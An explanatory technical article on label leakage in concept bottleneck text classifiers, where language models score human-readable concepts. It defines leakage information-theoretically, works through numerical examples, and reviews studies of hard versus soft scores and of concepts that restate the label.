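# Label leakage in concept scores produced by language models

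## Language models as concept scorers in interpretable classifiers

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a text, such as a star rating to a restaurant review or a risk category to a patient's notes. Large language models do this well, but nobody can tell from their inner workings why a given text got a given label. Some classifiers therefore work in two steps. A language model first answers a fixed list of plain questions about the text, such as whether a review mentions slow service, and a small formula then computes the label from those answers alone. Label leakage occurs when the language model infers the label and that inference influences its answers. The classifier then predicts well, but its questions explain little about why a text got its label.

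Each question stands for a concept, a named property of a text that a person could check. The language model that answers is the concept scorer, and its answer, written as a number, is a concept score. The formula at the end is the prediction layer, and the thing it predicts is the task label. A classifier whose final step sees only the concept scores is a concept bottleneck:

text → concept scores → prediction layer → task label

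The term "concept bottleneck model" comes from work on images. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote the prediction as $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, where $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept scores and $f$ turns the scores into a label. In their main example, $x$ is a knee x-ray, the concepts are ten clinical findings such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the label is an arthritis grade. Radiologists had already annotated the findings, so the researchers could train $g$ to reproduce them. They could also measure task accuracy (how well $f(g(x))$ predicts the label) separately from concept accuracy (how well $g(x)$ matches the annotated findings).

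Basing predictions on concept scores is meant to let users inspect and correct a classifier. The weights in the prediction layer show how much each concept counts across all cases. In a single case, the user can check a score against the text or image and overwrite it if it is wrong. For example, a radiologist who recognises a supposed bone spur as an artefact can change that score, and the predicted grade changes accordingly. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, accuracy rose well above that of an ordinary network. But they cautioned that if concept accuracy is low, the scores may not match the concepts they are named after, and there is no reason to expect a correction to have a meaningful effect.

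### The Text Bottleneck Model

The x-ray work needed human annotations of every concept. *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck* (Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Text Bottleneck Model, which doesn't need them because GPT-4 both generates and scores the concepts. GPT-4 is long out of date, but later systems work in much the same way.

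The procedure starts with no concepts and adds them one at a time. In each round, the program looks for training texts with similar concept scores that the current classifier gets wrong. For example, suppose the only concepts so far are "Atmosphere" and "Food Quality". One reviewer praises the food and ambiance but complains of a short menu and gives 3 stars, while another praises everything and gives 5. Both reviews receive the scores (+1, +1), so no classifier using only these scores can distinguish them. The program gives GPT-4 a set of such texts with their labels, a description of the dataset and the existing concepts, and asks for a new concept that would separate the texts, such as "Menu Variety". It uses another prompt to fix faulty wording. The program then retrains the prediction layer with the new concept and keeps the concept only if the classifier improves by a set margin on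 a sample of the training texts. It runs 30 rounds, so a finished model has at most 30 concepts.

Each concept has a name, a description, a question, a set of possible responses, a response guide listing what in a text would justify each response, and a mapping from responses to numbers. For "Build Quality" in product reviews, the question is what the review says about the product's build quality. "Positive" maps to +1, "negative" to −1, and both "uncertain" and "not applicable" to 0. The prediction layer therefore cannot distinguish a review that makes conflicting statements about build quality from one that never mentions it.

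Scoring is zero-shot, meaning GPT-4 gets the record and the text but no examples of how to answer that question. It first copies short snippets that could support each response, then weighs them against the guide and picks a response. The scoring prompt doesn't name the dataset or the task. Ordinary linear regression (for star ratings) or logistic regression (for categories) then learns one weight per concept, usually from 250 labelled texts.

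One of their restaurant reviews runs through the system as follows. GPT-4 finds the snippet "food for everyone, with 4 generations to feed" and scores "Menu Variety" +1. It also scores "Customer Recommendation" +1, but "Atmosphere" and "Value for Money" −1. The prediction layer gives recommendation and food quality the most weight and menu variety rather little. With weights invented here for illustration, and with "Food Quality" set to 0, the sum might be

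$$3.2 + 0.8(+1) + 0.7(0) + 0.2(+1) + 0.5(-1) + 0.6(-1) = 3.1,$$

or 3 stars, which is the rating the real system predicted. A user who rereads the review and decides that the writer liked the atmosphere after all can change that score from −1 to +1. The sum goes up to 4.1, and the user knows exactly why.

How much accuracy the bottleneck loses depends on the task. The table compares it with GPT-4 predicting the label directly from up to ten labelled examples, and with two models that Ludan and colleagues fine-tuned (trained further on the task itself), GPT-3.5 and the much smaller DeBERTa.

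| Dataset and measure | Text Bottleneck Model | GPT-4, direct | GPT-3.5, fine-tuned | DeBERTa, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.916 | 0.912 | 0.916 | 0.824 |
| CEBaB restaurant reviews, mean squared error in stars (lower is better) | 0.367 | 0.272 | 0.300 | 0.346 |
| Fake news detection, accuracy (higher is better) | 0.755 | 0.842 | 0.950 | 0.846 |

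On film reviews, the bottleneck loses no meaningful accuracy, since the gap between 0.916 and 0.912 is a single review out of 250. On restaurant reviews, its typical error is about 0.61 stars, compared with 0.52 when GPT-4 predicts the rating directly. On fake news, it does much worse than every other method in the table. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment breaks up naturally into separate judgements that can be added together, while in news the meaning of one judgement, such as whether a claim is true, can depend on another, such as when someone made it.

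### Hard and soft scores

The Text Bottleneck Model's scores are hard: they take a few fixed values. Language models also offer something finer, because they assign a probability to every possible next word. McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, used both kinds on hospital records. They put yes/no questions about each patient's notes to Flan-T5, an open model small enough to run inside a hospital, and fed the answers to a linear model. Their hard score is 1 if "yes" is the most probable next token and 0 otherwise. Their soft score for a concept is

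$$\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})},$$

so that a hesitant yes might come out as 0.55 and a confident one as 0.97. A more recent variant, in *Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (2025), classifies hate speech and replies to it from a list of adjectives; the soft score of each adjective is the total probability of the tokens that spell "yes".

Soft scores predict better than hard ones. Across the four tasks in *CHiLL*, switching from soft to hard scores lowered the AUROC by between 0.023 and 0.088. (AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The most instructive task is predicting death in hospital, because the diagnosis codes on patients' records provided reference values for ten of the concepts. A linear model reached 0.697 with the true codes, 0.699 with hard scores for the same ten diagnoses,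 and 0.752 with soft scores. Adding two broader questions to the soft-score model, whether the patient had a chronic illness and whether the condition was life-threatening, raised its AUROC to 0.806. Flan-T5 reached 0.816 when asked directly about the outcome.

The language model's soft answers about ten diagnoses predicted death better than the recorded diagnoses did. McInerney and colleagues attribute the advantage of soft scores to their ability to express uncertainty, which a forced yes or no discards. They also point out that diagnosis codes are noisy, so correct answers might predict death better than the recorded ones did. Another possible explanation is leakage, where the probability of "yes" to a question about kidney disease rises for any patient whose notes suggest severe illness, and the linear model picks up overall severity through the kidney disease score. The experiment doesn't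 separate these explanations, and each figure has an error margin of about 0.03, so the smaller differences are weak evidence. Concern about leakage through soft scores is common enough that *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) lists hard scores among the proposed remedies for leakage in image models.

### Systems of 2025 and 2026

Developers now build such classifiers for many kinds of text. *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) comes closest to the original method. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposes ten yes/no concepts and scores all ten in a single call per text, and logistic regression predicts the label from the scores. The classifier's errors then guide the next set of proposals. For news topics, the concept with the largest weight is whether the text uses sports terminology, such as athletes' names and league abbreviations.

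Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, use two language models. GPT-5.4 receives pairs of texts that the current classifier ranks in the wrong order and proposes about 90 concepts a round. The far cheaper GPT-4.1-nano then scores each concept by picking from a short list of values. GPT-4.1-nano also outputs a confidence, but the software discards it, so the scores are hard. The final model is an ensemble of decision trees that also takes tabular data such as prices and dates, so the method is related to the concept bottleneck but isn't a strict case of it. The advertising company Teads uses concepts of this kind in live models that predict clicks, and in one trial gross revenue rose by 6.6 percent.

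Interpretable classifiers have the strongest appeal in medicine. In *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models*, Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2026) let clinicians review each round of concepts. One of their models uses emergency-room notes to predict whether a child with a head injury will turn out to have a brain injury, using a linear model over five yes/no concepts. The first round reached an AUROC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of the concepts was "brain bleed", which doctors usually learn about only from a CT scan, but many of the children had come from other hospitals with the diagnosis already in their notes. The team removed those cases, reworded the questions and got 0.90. Because the concepts changed too, the drop of 0.02 doesn't measure the effect of the leak. The clinicians noticed the problem because the concept had a name, which is a merit of the design. In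 *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) also use Llama 3 to draw yes/no concepts from notes on intensive-care patients, and combine them with laboratory data to diagnose acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a form of lung failure.

Concepts can also be much more abstract than a bleed. In *LLM-based feature generation from text for interpretable machine learning*, Balek, Sýkora and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 rate research abstracts as low, medium or high in rigour and novelty, then used the ratings to predict citations and expert grades. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) model how annotators decide whether an AI's output is safe. They mark each of 483 concepts as present or absent by comparing numerical representations of the text and of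 the concept's name, without asking a language model to judge the text at this stage. They want the scores to record only what a text mentions, and the prediction layer to account for its harmfulness.

### What accuracy leaves open

In the table above, GPT-4 is both the scorer inside the bottleneck and a baseline that predicts the label directly from the review. On film reviews, the bottleneck model and the baseline perform about equally well. This result would be expected if GPT-4 measured each concept soundly and the linear layer combined the scores well, but also if GPT-4 recognised that a review was favourable and adjusted its concept scores to match. Even two scores with three possible values each could encode a rating from 1 to 5 stars, because they have nine combinations, and a Text Bottleneck Model can have thirty scores.

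Task accuracy is more informative about leakage when the scorer cannot do the task unaided. Butler and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on predicting whether applicants for home-equity credit were at risk of default. Asked directly, the model was right 50.7 percent of the time on a balanced test set. It labeled 80 to 84 percent of the risky applicants risky, but also 74 to 86 percent of the safe ones, so its guesses held almost no information about risk. A bottleneck built on the same model's answers about concepts, such as whether a debt ratio exceeds 40, reached 69.0 percent. Leakage of the model's direct guesses into the concept scores cannot explain that 18-point gain. On news topics, accuracy was 89.7 percent when the model was asked directly and 81.3 percent through the concepts. The concept scores clearly did not contain all the model's information about the topic, but they may have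 leaked some of it, and the accuracy figure does not show how much.

Butler and colleagues say that developers should also validate concept scores separately from task accuracy. Ludan and colleagues had students answer the same concept questions as GPT-4. The median correlation between the students' scores and GPT-4's was 0.81 on restaurant reviews, which is good evidence that most of GPT-4's scores there measure roughly what they are meant to. On fake news it was 0.32. Even where the correlation was 0.81, GPT-4's scores could differ from the students' in the direction of the label, and the students' own scores may reflect their overall impression of the review, since they also read all of it.

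Information about the label can get into the scores at four stages:

- Choice of concepts: a concept may simply ask for the label, as when Narain and colleagues included the scorer's overall impression of whether the patient had ARDS.
- Scoring prompt: the prompt may name the task or its labels, or list concepts that together give them away.
- Input text: the text may state the label, like a Yelp review whose writer announces that she is taking off a star.
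- Correction of scores: someone may revise the values with the label in view, as Koh and colleagues did when they cleaned up noisy bird annotations by giving every photograph of a species that species' majority attributes.

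## When a concept score carries label information it should not

Diners who wait an hour for their food tend to give fewer stars, so a sound score for "mentions slow service" will help predict the rating. That correlation is the reason for having the concept. The score leaks only if it carries more information about the rating than the review's remarks on service do. Let $Y$ be the task label, $S$ the concept score, and $C$ the reference concept value, which is the value a careful reader would give from the concept's definition alone, without regard to the label.

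### Two definitions

Mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Its unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin, and it is zero when $A$ and $B$ are independent. The conditional version, $I(A;B\mid C)$, is the average reduction for someone who already knows $C$. A concept score leaks when

$$I(S;Y\mid C) > 0.$$

Among reviews that do mention slow service, the score leaks if the scorer answers "yes" more often for one-star reviews than for four-star reviews. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as information about the label that is in the scores but not in the true concepts.

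Under a rival definition, from Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, a concept leaks when $I(S;Y) > I(C;Y)$, that is, when the score predicts the label better than the true concept does. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, measure the size of this difference. They subtract $I(C;Y)$ from $I(S;Y)$ and divide by the uncertainty in the label. They replace any negative result with zero because they interpret a negative result as a sign that the model learned the concept badly.

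Either definition can apply to one concept or to a whole list, and the results can differ. Suppose the score for "Menu Variety" partly reflects how good the food was. Judged alone, that score leaks. But if "Food Quality" is also on the list, the reference values of the two concepts together may account for all the information the score carries about the rating. Parisini and colleagues call this interconcept leakage and give the example of a score for a tumour's grade (how aggressive it looks under a microscope) that also contains information about its stage (how far the cancer has spread). Such leakage misleads anyone who reads the classifier's weights, even if the classifier gets no information beyond what the listed concepts contain.

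There is also a ceiling on leakage. If $X$ is the text and the scorer sees nothing else, then

$$I(S;Y\mid C) \le I(X;Y\mid C),$$

so the scores cannot leak more about the label than the text contains beyond the concepts. A list of concepts that captured everything relevant would leave nothing to leak. Real lists rarely do, and *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) blames leakage on insufficient concept sets. Parisini and colleagues tested this on networks trained on artificial data. When they removed about a third of the concepts, leakage rose in eight of nine model classes. (Espinosa Zarlenga argues that with incomplete concepts some leakage is worth having.) The ceiling no longer holds if the pipeline itself passes the label to the scorer.

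### A leaking scorer with 90 percent accuracy

Suppose the label is whether a review is favourable, and half of all reviews are. The concept is whether the review mentions the weather. Half of them do, whatever their verdict, so $C$ is a fair coin independent of $Y$. The scorer reads the text correctly 80 percent of the time. The rest of the time it answers with the true label, "yes" for a favourable review and "no" for an unfavourable one. The probability of a "yes" is then:

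| | Unfavourable ($Y=0$) | Favourable ($Y=1$) |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of the weather ($C=0$) | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mentions the weather ($C=1$) | 0.8 | 1 |

Without leakage, the two entries in each row would be equal.

The scores match the reference values 90 percent of the time, because an answer copied from the label is right by luck half the time. The concept itself is useless for the task, with $I(C;Y)=0$. Yet the score agrees with the label in $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 60$ percent of reviews. Writing $h(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$,

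$$I(S;Y)=1-h(0.6)\approx 0.029 \text{ bits},$$

$$I(S;Y\mid C)=h(0.9)-\tfrac{1}{2}h(0.8)\approx 0.108 \text{ bits}.$$

The second figure is larger because someone with both values can see where they differ. They differ in one review out of ten, and in those reviews the scorer must have answered with the label, so that person knows the label for certain.

A tenth of a bit looks harmless, but concept bottlenecks add up many scores. Take 25 such concepts, with scores that are independent of one another once $Y$ is fixed, and let the prediction layer go with the majority. It is right whenever at least 13 scores agree with the label:

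$$\sum_{j=13}^{25}\binom{25}{j}\,0.6^{\,j}\,0.4^{\,25-j}\approx 0.85.$$

A classifier built on 25 irrelevant concepts, each scored with 90 percent accuracy, is right 85 percent of the time. From its weights, a user could infer that remarks about the weather make a review favourable. If the user corrected every score to its reference value, the classifier's accuracy would fall to 50 percent.

Another scorer also reads correctly 80 percent of the time but otherwise tosses a coin. Its concept accuracy is also 90 percent, but its majority vote is no better than chance. Concept accuracy does not distinguish the two scorers because it counts errors regardless of where they occur.

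In practice the scorer rarely has access to the label and has to guess it. All 25 scores then lean towards the same guess, so adding concepts averages out errors in individual scores but not errors in the guess. If the guess is right 75 percent of the time, a vote over 25 concepts is about 67 percent accurate, and adding more cannot raise that above 75 percent. The scorer's own accuracy at the task therefore limits what leakage can contribute, although a trained prediction layer could do slightly better if the scores also carried the scorer's degree of confidence. The same limit rules out leaked guesses as the source of Butler and colleagues' gain on home-equity credit.

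### Where the definitions disagree

Both definitions detect leakage in the weather example, but they disagree when the concept is informative and the scorer is unreliable. Suppose the concept is "praises the food", which holds for 90 percent of favourable reviews and 10 percent of unfavourable ones. The scorer reads the text correctly 60 percent of the time, answers at random 20 percent of the time, and returns the label as its score the remaining 20 percent.

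The true concept agrees with the label in 90 percent of reviews, so $I(C;Y)=1-h(0.9)\approx 0.53$ bits. The score agrees with it in $0.6\times 0.9+0.2\times 0.5+0.2=84$ percent, so $I(S;Y)=1-h(0.84)\approx 0.37$ bits. Because the score predicts the label worse than the true concept does, there is no leakage under the rival definition, even though the scorer copied the label in a fifth of its answers. Among reviews that praise the food, the scorer answers "yes" for 90 percent of the favourable ones but only 70 percent of the unfavourable ones. This difference makes the conditional measure positive, at about 0.019 bits.

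An identity shows where the disagreement comes from:

$$I(S;Y)-I(C;Y)=I(S;Y\mid C)-I(C;Y\mid S).$$

The last term is the information about the label that the true concept could still add once the score is known, and it grows as the scorer misreads more texts. The rival definition therefore measures leakage minus a penalty for misreading. Since the penalty is never negative, a positive difference always means that the conditional measure is positive too, but a difference of zero or below doesn't show whether there is leakage.

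This matters for language models because they misread. GPT-4's scores on fake news agreed only weakly with the students', so they could leak a lot of label information without meeting the rival definition. In the hospital records of McInerney and colleagues, leakage and misreading may also have cancelled out, leaving the hard scores about as predictive as the recorded diagnoses. The conditional definition is better for language models, and "label leakage" has that meaning from here on.

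### Leakage in trained bottlenecks

Researchers first found leakage in networks trained on annotated concepts, mostly for images. Such a network predicts the concepts, then uses them to predict the label. It can learn both steps together, in joint training, or learn the concepts first and the label afterwards, in sequential training. In independent training, the layer that predicts the label learns from the annotated concept values and receives the network's own scores only when it is in use.

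Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, took the knee x-rays that Koh and colleagues had used and built bottlenecks with a single concept each. They also gave the true value of that concept to a model they called the oracle. A bottleneck whose score conveyed only the concept should not do much better than the oracle, but the jointly trained ones did for all ten concepts. With the tenth concept, for instance, the typical error in predicting the arthritis grade was 0.44 for the joint model and 0.80 for the oracle. Joint training rewards the network for any adjustment to a concept score that improves the final prediction, and a continuous score can be adjusted in many ways.

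Margeloiu and colleagues considered the other two methods roughly equal to the oracle and suggested that independent training might be the only sound method. The problem may be wider than that, because in their own results the sequential model's error was slightly lower than the oracle's for nine of the ten concepts.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that soft scores leak even if the network learns the concepts without using the task labels. The task was to classify handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, whether the digit is a four and whether it is a five. They then removed every four and five from the data. Both concepts were now false for every image, so a classifier that used them should have been right half the time, but it was right 69 percent of the time.

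The network learned a boundary between fours and everything else, and its probability for "four" depends on how far an image lies from that boundary. A seven and a six can both be clear non-fours and still get different probabilities. Those small differences preserve rough information about where the images lie relative to each other, which the prediction layer can use to separate odd from even. Mahinpei and colleagues reached 92 percent accuracy on a similar task using 100 soft scores for meaningless concepts, defined by random cuts through the space of images.

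These findings apply to language models only by analogy, because the experiments used small image networks. Developers don't normally train a language model scorer together with the prediction layer, so the reward that Margeloiu and colleagues identified is not directly present. A weaker version may remain in systems that generate concepts and keep those that improve accuracy, because leaky scores can improve accuracy. The result of Mahinpei and colleagues applies more directly to soft scores that a developer computes from the probability of "yes". *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such leakage. If a bird doesn't have a grey breast, a person would score that concept 0, but a soft scorer might give it 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a grey head, and the 0.2 is a hint about the species.

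### Whether hard scores can leak

If the trouble lies in the decimals, rounding should cure it. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, state this most plainly: turning soft scores into yes or no prevents leakage completely. They tested it on artificial data (clusters of points) and on the odd-or-even task, with threes and fours as the concepts. Accuracy was as follows:

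| Dataset | Justified by the concepts | Hard scores | Soft scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters, concept unrelated to the label | 0.50 | 0.495 | 0.856 |
| Clusters, concept never present | 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.981 |
| Odd or even, threes and fours removed | 0.50 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| Odd or even, all digits | 0.60 | 0.596 | 0.642 |

In the last row, knowing whether a digit is a three or a four determines the label for about a fifth of the images. A guess on the rest is right half the time, so the concepts justify an accuracy of 60 percent. In every row, the hard scores give an accuracy close to what the concepts justify.

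Parisini and colleagues go further and hold that hard bottlenecks cannot leak "by definition", because the network learns the concepts independently of the task and the scores are binary before they reach the prediction layer. In *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024) measure leakage on the assumption that the hard bottleneck has none. They use the formula $I(S;Y\mid C)$, but with soft scores as $S$ and the hard representation of the concepts as $C$.

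A language model violates the first of those two conditions. It was not trained on the dataset's labels, but its training data included a great many reviews and it can usually recognise a favourable one, so its answers about the concepts may depend on the task. Rounding makes each score coarser, but a list of coarse scores can still encode a label. The scores in the weather example leaked even though they were all hard. The experiments of Lockhart and colleagues don't apply to this case because their networks had no way to infer the label and use it.

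Mahinpei and colleagues also doubted that hard scores prevent leakage, but their evidence shows a fault in the choice of concepts instead. With 100 random cuts, hard scores predicted odd or even with 78 percent accuracy. The hard value of a random cut is the side on which an image falls, which is also its reference value, so a correct hard score adds nothing once $C$ is known. The 78 percent therefore shows that a large enough set of meaningless concepts can predict a label. Soft scores raised accuracy by a further 14 points, and that gain is leakage.

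Rounding should still help with language models. Suppose a patient's notes don't mention kidney disease, and the probability of "yes" is 0.03 if the patient seems fairly well and 0.10 if the patient seems gravely ill. A soft score keeps this difference, while a hard score is 0 in both cases. But if the notes are ambiguous and the same impression moves the probability from 0.45 to 0.55, the hard score changes from 0 to 1. On this reasoning, leakage through hard scores would occur mostly in texts where the concept is hard to judge, and vague concepts would leak the most.

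### Annotation errors that depend on the outcome

Social scientists face the same problem when they use a classifier to label many documents and then use those labels as a predictor in a regression, much as a prediction layer uses concept scores. Statisticians call errors in a predictor differential if they still depend on the outcome after accounting for the other predictors (TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan, 2023, *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*). Differential error is the statistical counterpart of label leakage, with the concept score as the predictor and the task label as the outcome.

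Random errors in a single predictor make its effect look smaller than it is, but differential errors, which vary with the outcome, can bias results in any direction. TeBlunthuis and colleagues illustrate this with Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 comments from news sites. Perspective agreed with human annotators 92 percent of the time, but it wrongly labeled comments as toxic more often when the writer disclosed a racial or ethnic identity. They then predicted such disclosure from a comment's toxicity and its number of likes. When they used Perspective's labels instead of human ones, the regression no longer detected the direct link between likes and disclosure and attributed it to toxicity. A concept score that leaks label information could similarly reduce the weight a model gives to sound concepts.

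A simulation in *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) shows that high overall accuracy gives little protection against this. Here the annotated variable is the outcome, whether a patient's notes mention a bad reaction to a drug. The true effect of the new drug is 1.0. An annotator who is 85 percent accurate and errs at random leads to an estimate of 0.62. Two annotators who are about 94 percent accurate, but whose errors fall mainly on patients who took one particular drug, lead to estimates of 0.37 and 1.43.

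A language model's errors can depend on the outcome even when the model does not guess the outcome. Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, used a 7-billion-parameter language model to mark which of 35,618 LinkedIn job postings offered remote work, and then estimated how much more the remote jobs paid. The model rarely marked an on-site job as remote, but it missed 55 percent of the remote jobs, and these paid about 8 percent more than comparable remote jobs that it caught. As a result, the estimated pay gap was 9 percent instead of about 15 percent. According to Farahat, the model caught postings that announced remote work at the top of a short text but missed those that mentioned it once in a long one, and better-paid jobs have longer postings.

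Farahat's remote-work labels leak pay under the conditional definition, and the leak makes remote work look less closely tied to pay than it is. The definition covers statistical dependence, whatever its cause. A positive $I(S;Y\mid C)$ could come from a scorer that inferred the label, or from one that scores long texts poorly when long texts tend to have one label. Telling these apart requires an experiment that changes what the scorer can infer. A statistical correction of the kind that Farahat and TeBlunthuis and colleagues propose doesn't require knowing the cause, but it does require a sample of trustworthy reference values.

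### When the reference value is in doubt

Everything so far assumes that $C$ is known. In practice it comes from annotators, and their mistakes can look like leakage. In the "praises the food" example, a perfect scorer would have $S=C$. If the only reference values come from an annotator who gets 10 percent of reviews wrong at random, this scorer appears to leak 0.21 bits, about eleven times as much as the careless scorer that really did copy the label. The rival definition also wrongly indicates leakage, because the score is more accurate than the reference and therefore predicts the label better. McInerney and colleagues raised this possibility about their noisy diagnosis codes.

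Annotators can also hide leakage. If their view of the label influences their answers, $C$ already contains part of the leaked information, and the measure no longer counts that part. Farahat found that a human reader's judgements of whether a job was remote varied with pay about three times as steeply when the salary was visible in the posting as when it was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive rather than conclusive, and recommends hiding the outcome from whoever supplies reference values. A restaurant review's star rating is easy to hide, but annotators will still form an opinion of the verdict from the text.

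Whether a score leaks also depends on how finely the concept is defined. One reviewer writes that the service was "a little slow", and another that it took forty minutes to get a glass of water. For the concept "mentions slow service", the correct answer is yes for both. A score that is higher for the second review will predict the rating better than the yes/no reference does, so by the definition it leaks. If the concept had been how slow the service was, the same score would be correct. A developer has to decide which concept was intended before treating the score as the scorer's error.

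Some concepts may have no single right value. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) treats disagreement between a language model and human annotators as possible evidence of a fault in the written instructions, the reference labels or the model. In its two applications, clearer instructions reduced the errors they were aimed at. Clearer instructions can help when a concept is badly described, but *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) advises against using language models at all where experts disagree in meaningful ways about the thing being measured. The rigour of a research abstract, one of the concepts that Balek and colleagues had Llama 2 rate, may be of this kind. Two careful readers can have good reasons to rate the same abstract differently, and $I(S;Y\mid C)$ then depends on which of them supplies $C$.

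## Concepts that restate the label

Label restatement occurs when a concept's definition is the task question in other words. For example, a classifier that predicts whether a restaurant review is favourable might use the concept "overall satisfaction with the restaurant". A language model could score that concept perfectly, and the prediction layer would need nothing else. But anyone who asked why the classifier called a review favourable would learn only that the reviewer was satisfied.

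Leakage in the strict sense is a fault in the score, while restatement is a fault in the concept. If a concept restates the label exactly, then $C=Y$, and someone who knows the reference value already knows the label. It follows that $I(S;Y\mid C)=0$ however the scorer behaves. The rival definition also gives no leakage, because no score can predict the label better than the label itself does. More generally,

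$$I(S;Y\mid C)\le H(Y\mid C),$$

where $H(Y\mid C)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concept is known. The closer a concept comes to the label, the less room there is for leakage, so a leakage measure gives its most reassuring results for the concepts that explain least.

Correcting the scores doesn't help either. A user who overwrites the score for "overall satisfaction" is typing in the answer, so an experiment on such corrections would show a large but meaningless gain in accuracy.

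Unlike leakage, restatement can often be found by a developer who reads the concept definitions before scoring any text. Much of the literature calls both faults leakage. Ludan and colleagues, for example, describe information leakage as having the labelling task as a concept, so their leakage figures are counts of restatement.

### How often language models propose such concepts

Three of the researchers behind the Text Bottleneck Model rated the concepts that GPT-4 had generated for six datasets against five criteria, and settled disagreements by majority vote. The most common fault was duplicating another concept, at 25 percent of concepts. Leakage, meaning that a concept directly performed the task, came next at 15 percent. They rated 9 percent as harder to score than the task itself, 6 percent as subjective and 1 percent as irrelevant to the task.

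The rate of leakage varied a great deal between datasets. Ludan, Lyu and colleagues, in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Classification with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, the first version of their paper, give the counts:

| Dataset | Concepts | Leaky concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Poem Sentiment | 15 | 8 |
| Yelp reviews | 15 | 4 |
| Amazon reviews | 29 | 3 |
| CEBaB restaurant reviews | 20 | 2 |
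| Hate speech | 28 | 1 |
| Fake news | 15 | 0 |
| All six | 122 | 18 |

Without Poem Sentiment, the rate falls to 9 percent. That dataset's task is to label a line of verse as negative, positive, mixed or without emotional impact. GPT-4's concepts for it include "Expressed negativity", "Mixed Emotion References" and "Presence of Neutral Sentiments", which nearly repeat the labels. This may be because a single line of verse has few separate properties to ask about.

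These raters were judging their own system, and under their guide they decided for themselves what counted as leaking. A stricter reader might dispute the zero for fake news, where the concepts include "Credible Information" and "Fact Checking". The six datasets also leave out AG News, whose articles the classifier has to sort into business, science and technology, sports, and world news. The first four concepts GPT-4 found for it were "Science and technology aspect", "Political issues discussed", "Business Activities Mentioned" and "Sports Terminology Used", one for each label. The 15 percent figure is therefore a rough estimate for six datasets, and the problem could be much worse on other tasks.

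The Text Bottleneck Model keeps only the concepts that improve accuracy. This favours concepts that restate the label, since few others improve a classifier more. The method also prompts GPT-4 to make each concept as relevant to the labels as possible. Its prompt for repairing faulty concepts includes an example called "review sentiment", meaning the reviewer's overall feeling towards a product. In the example, two overlapping answers are fixed but the concept is kept, although it would usually be the label for a classifier of product reviews.

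Some evidence suggests that concepts that restate the label improve accuracy. Ludan and colleagues built the classifier for CEBaB five times, with mean squared errors of 0.29, 0.36, 0.43, 0.48 and 0.48. The two best versions both contained concepts that the researchers considered leaky, such as "Dining Experience" and "Overall Restaurant Quality". The best version nearly matched the 0.272 that GPT-4 reached by predicting the rating directly, as expected if one of its concepts was in effect the rating. But with only five runs, any given pair would take the top two places one time in ten even if leaky concepts made no difference.

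### The 2026 audit

*Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) measures restatement on ten yes/no tasks from seven collections of texts. Each task had 1,000 texts, half of them with the label. The paper compares its own method, which looks for narrower features, with the Text Bottleneck Model, using GPT-4o-mini to generate and score the latter's concepts. For three of the tasks, it also reports the balanced accuracy of predicting the label from a single concept. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on texts with the label and on texts without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

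| Task | Concept | Concept alone | Whole bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports news or not | mention of athlete or sports team | 0.972 | 0.980 (2 concepts) |
| World news or not | global political and social issues | 0.790 | 0.830 (4 concepts) |
| Sarcastic or not | mock sincerity | 0.713 | 0.705 (6 concepts) |

One concept accounts for nearly all of the sports classifier's performance, and the other five concepts in the sarcasm classifier add nothing. A prediction layer that relies on one yes/no answer can only repeat or reverse it, so these classifiers amount to GPT-4o-mini answering a single question about the text. Wang and colleagues call this a renamed classifier. Their standard example is a sports-terminology concept in a sports news classifier, which is almost exactly the concept with the largest weight in Butler and colleagues' system.

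The scores for "mention of athlete or sports team" have a correlation of 0.94 with the label, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues treat a concept with a correlation above 0.60 as a near-paraphrase of the label, and the Text Bottleneck Model produced at least one such concept on four of the ten tasks. All four tasks come from a single one of the seven text collections, AG News, which they split into one task per topic. News topics may be especially prone to restatement, because the topic of an article is little more than a summary of what it mentions.

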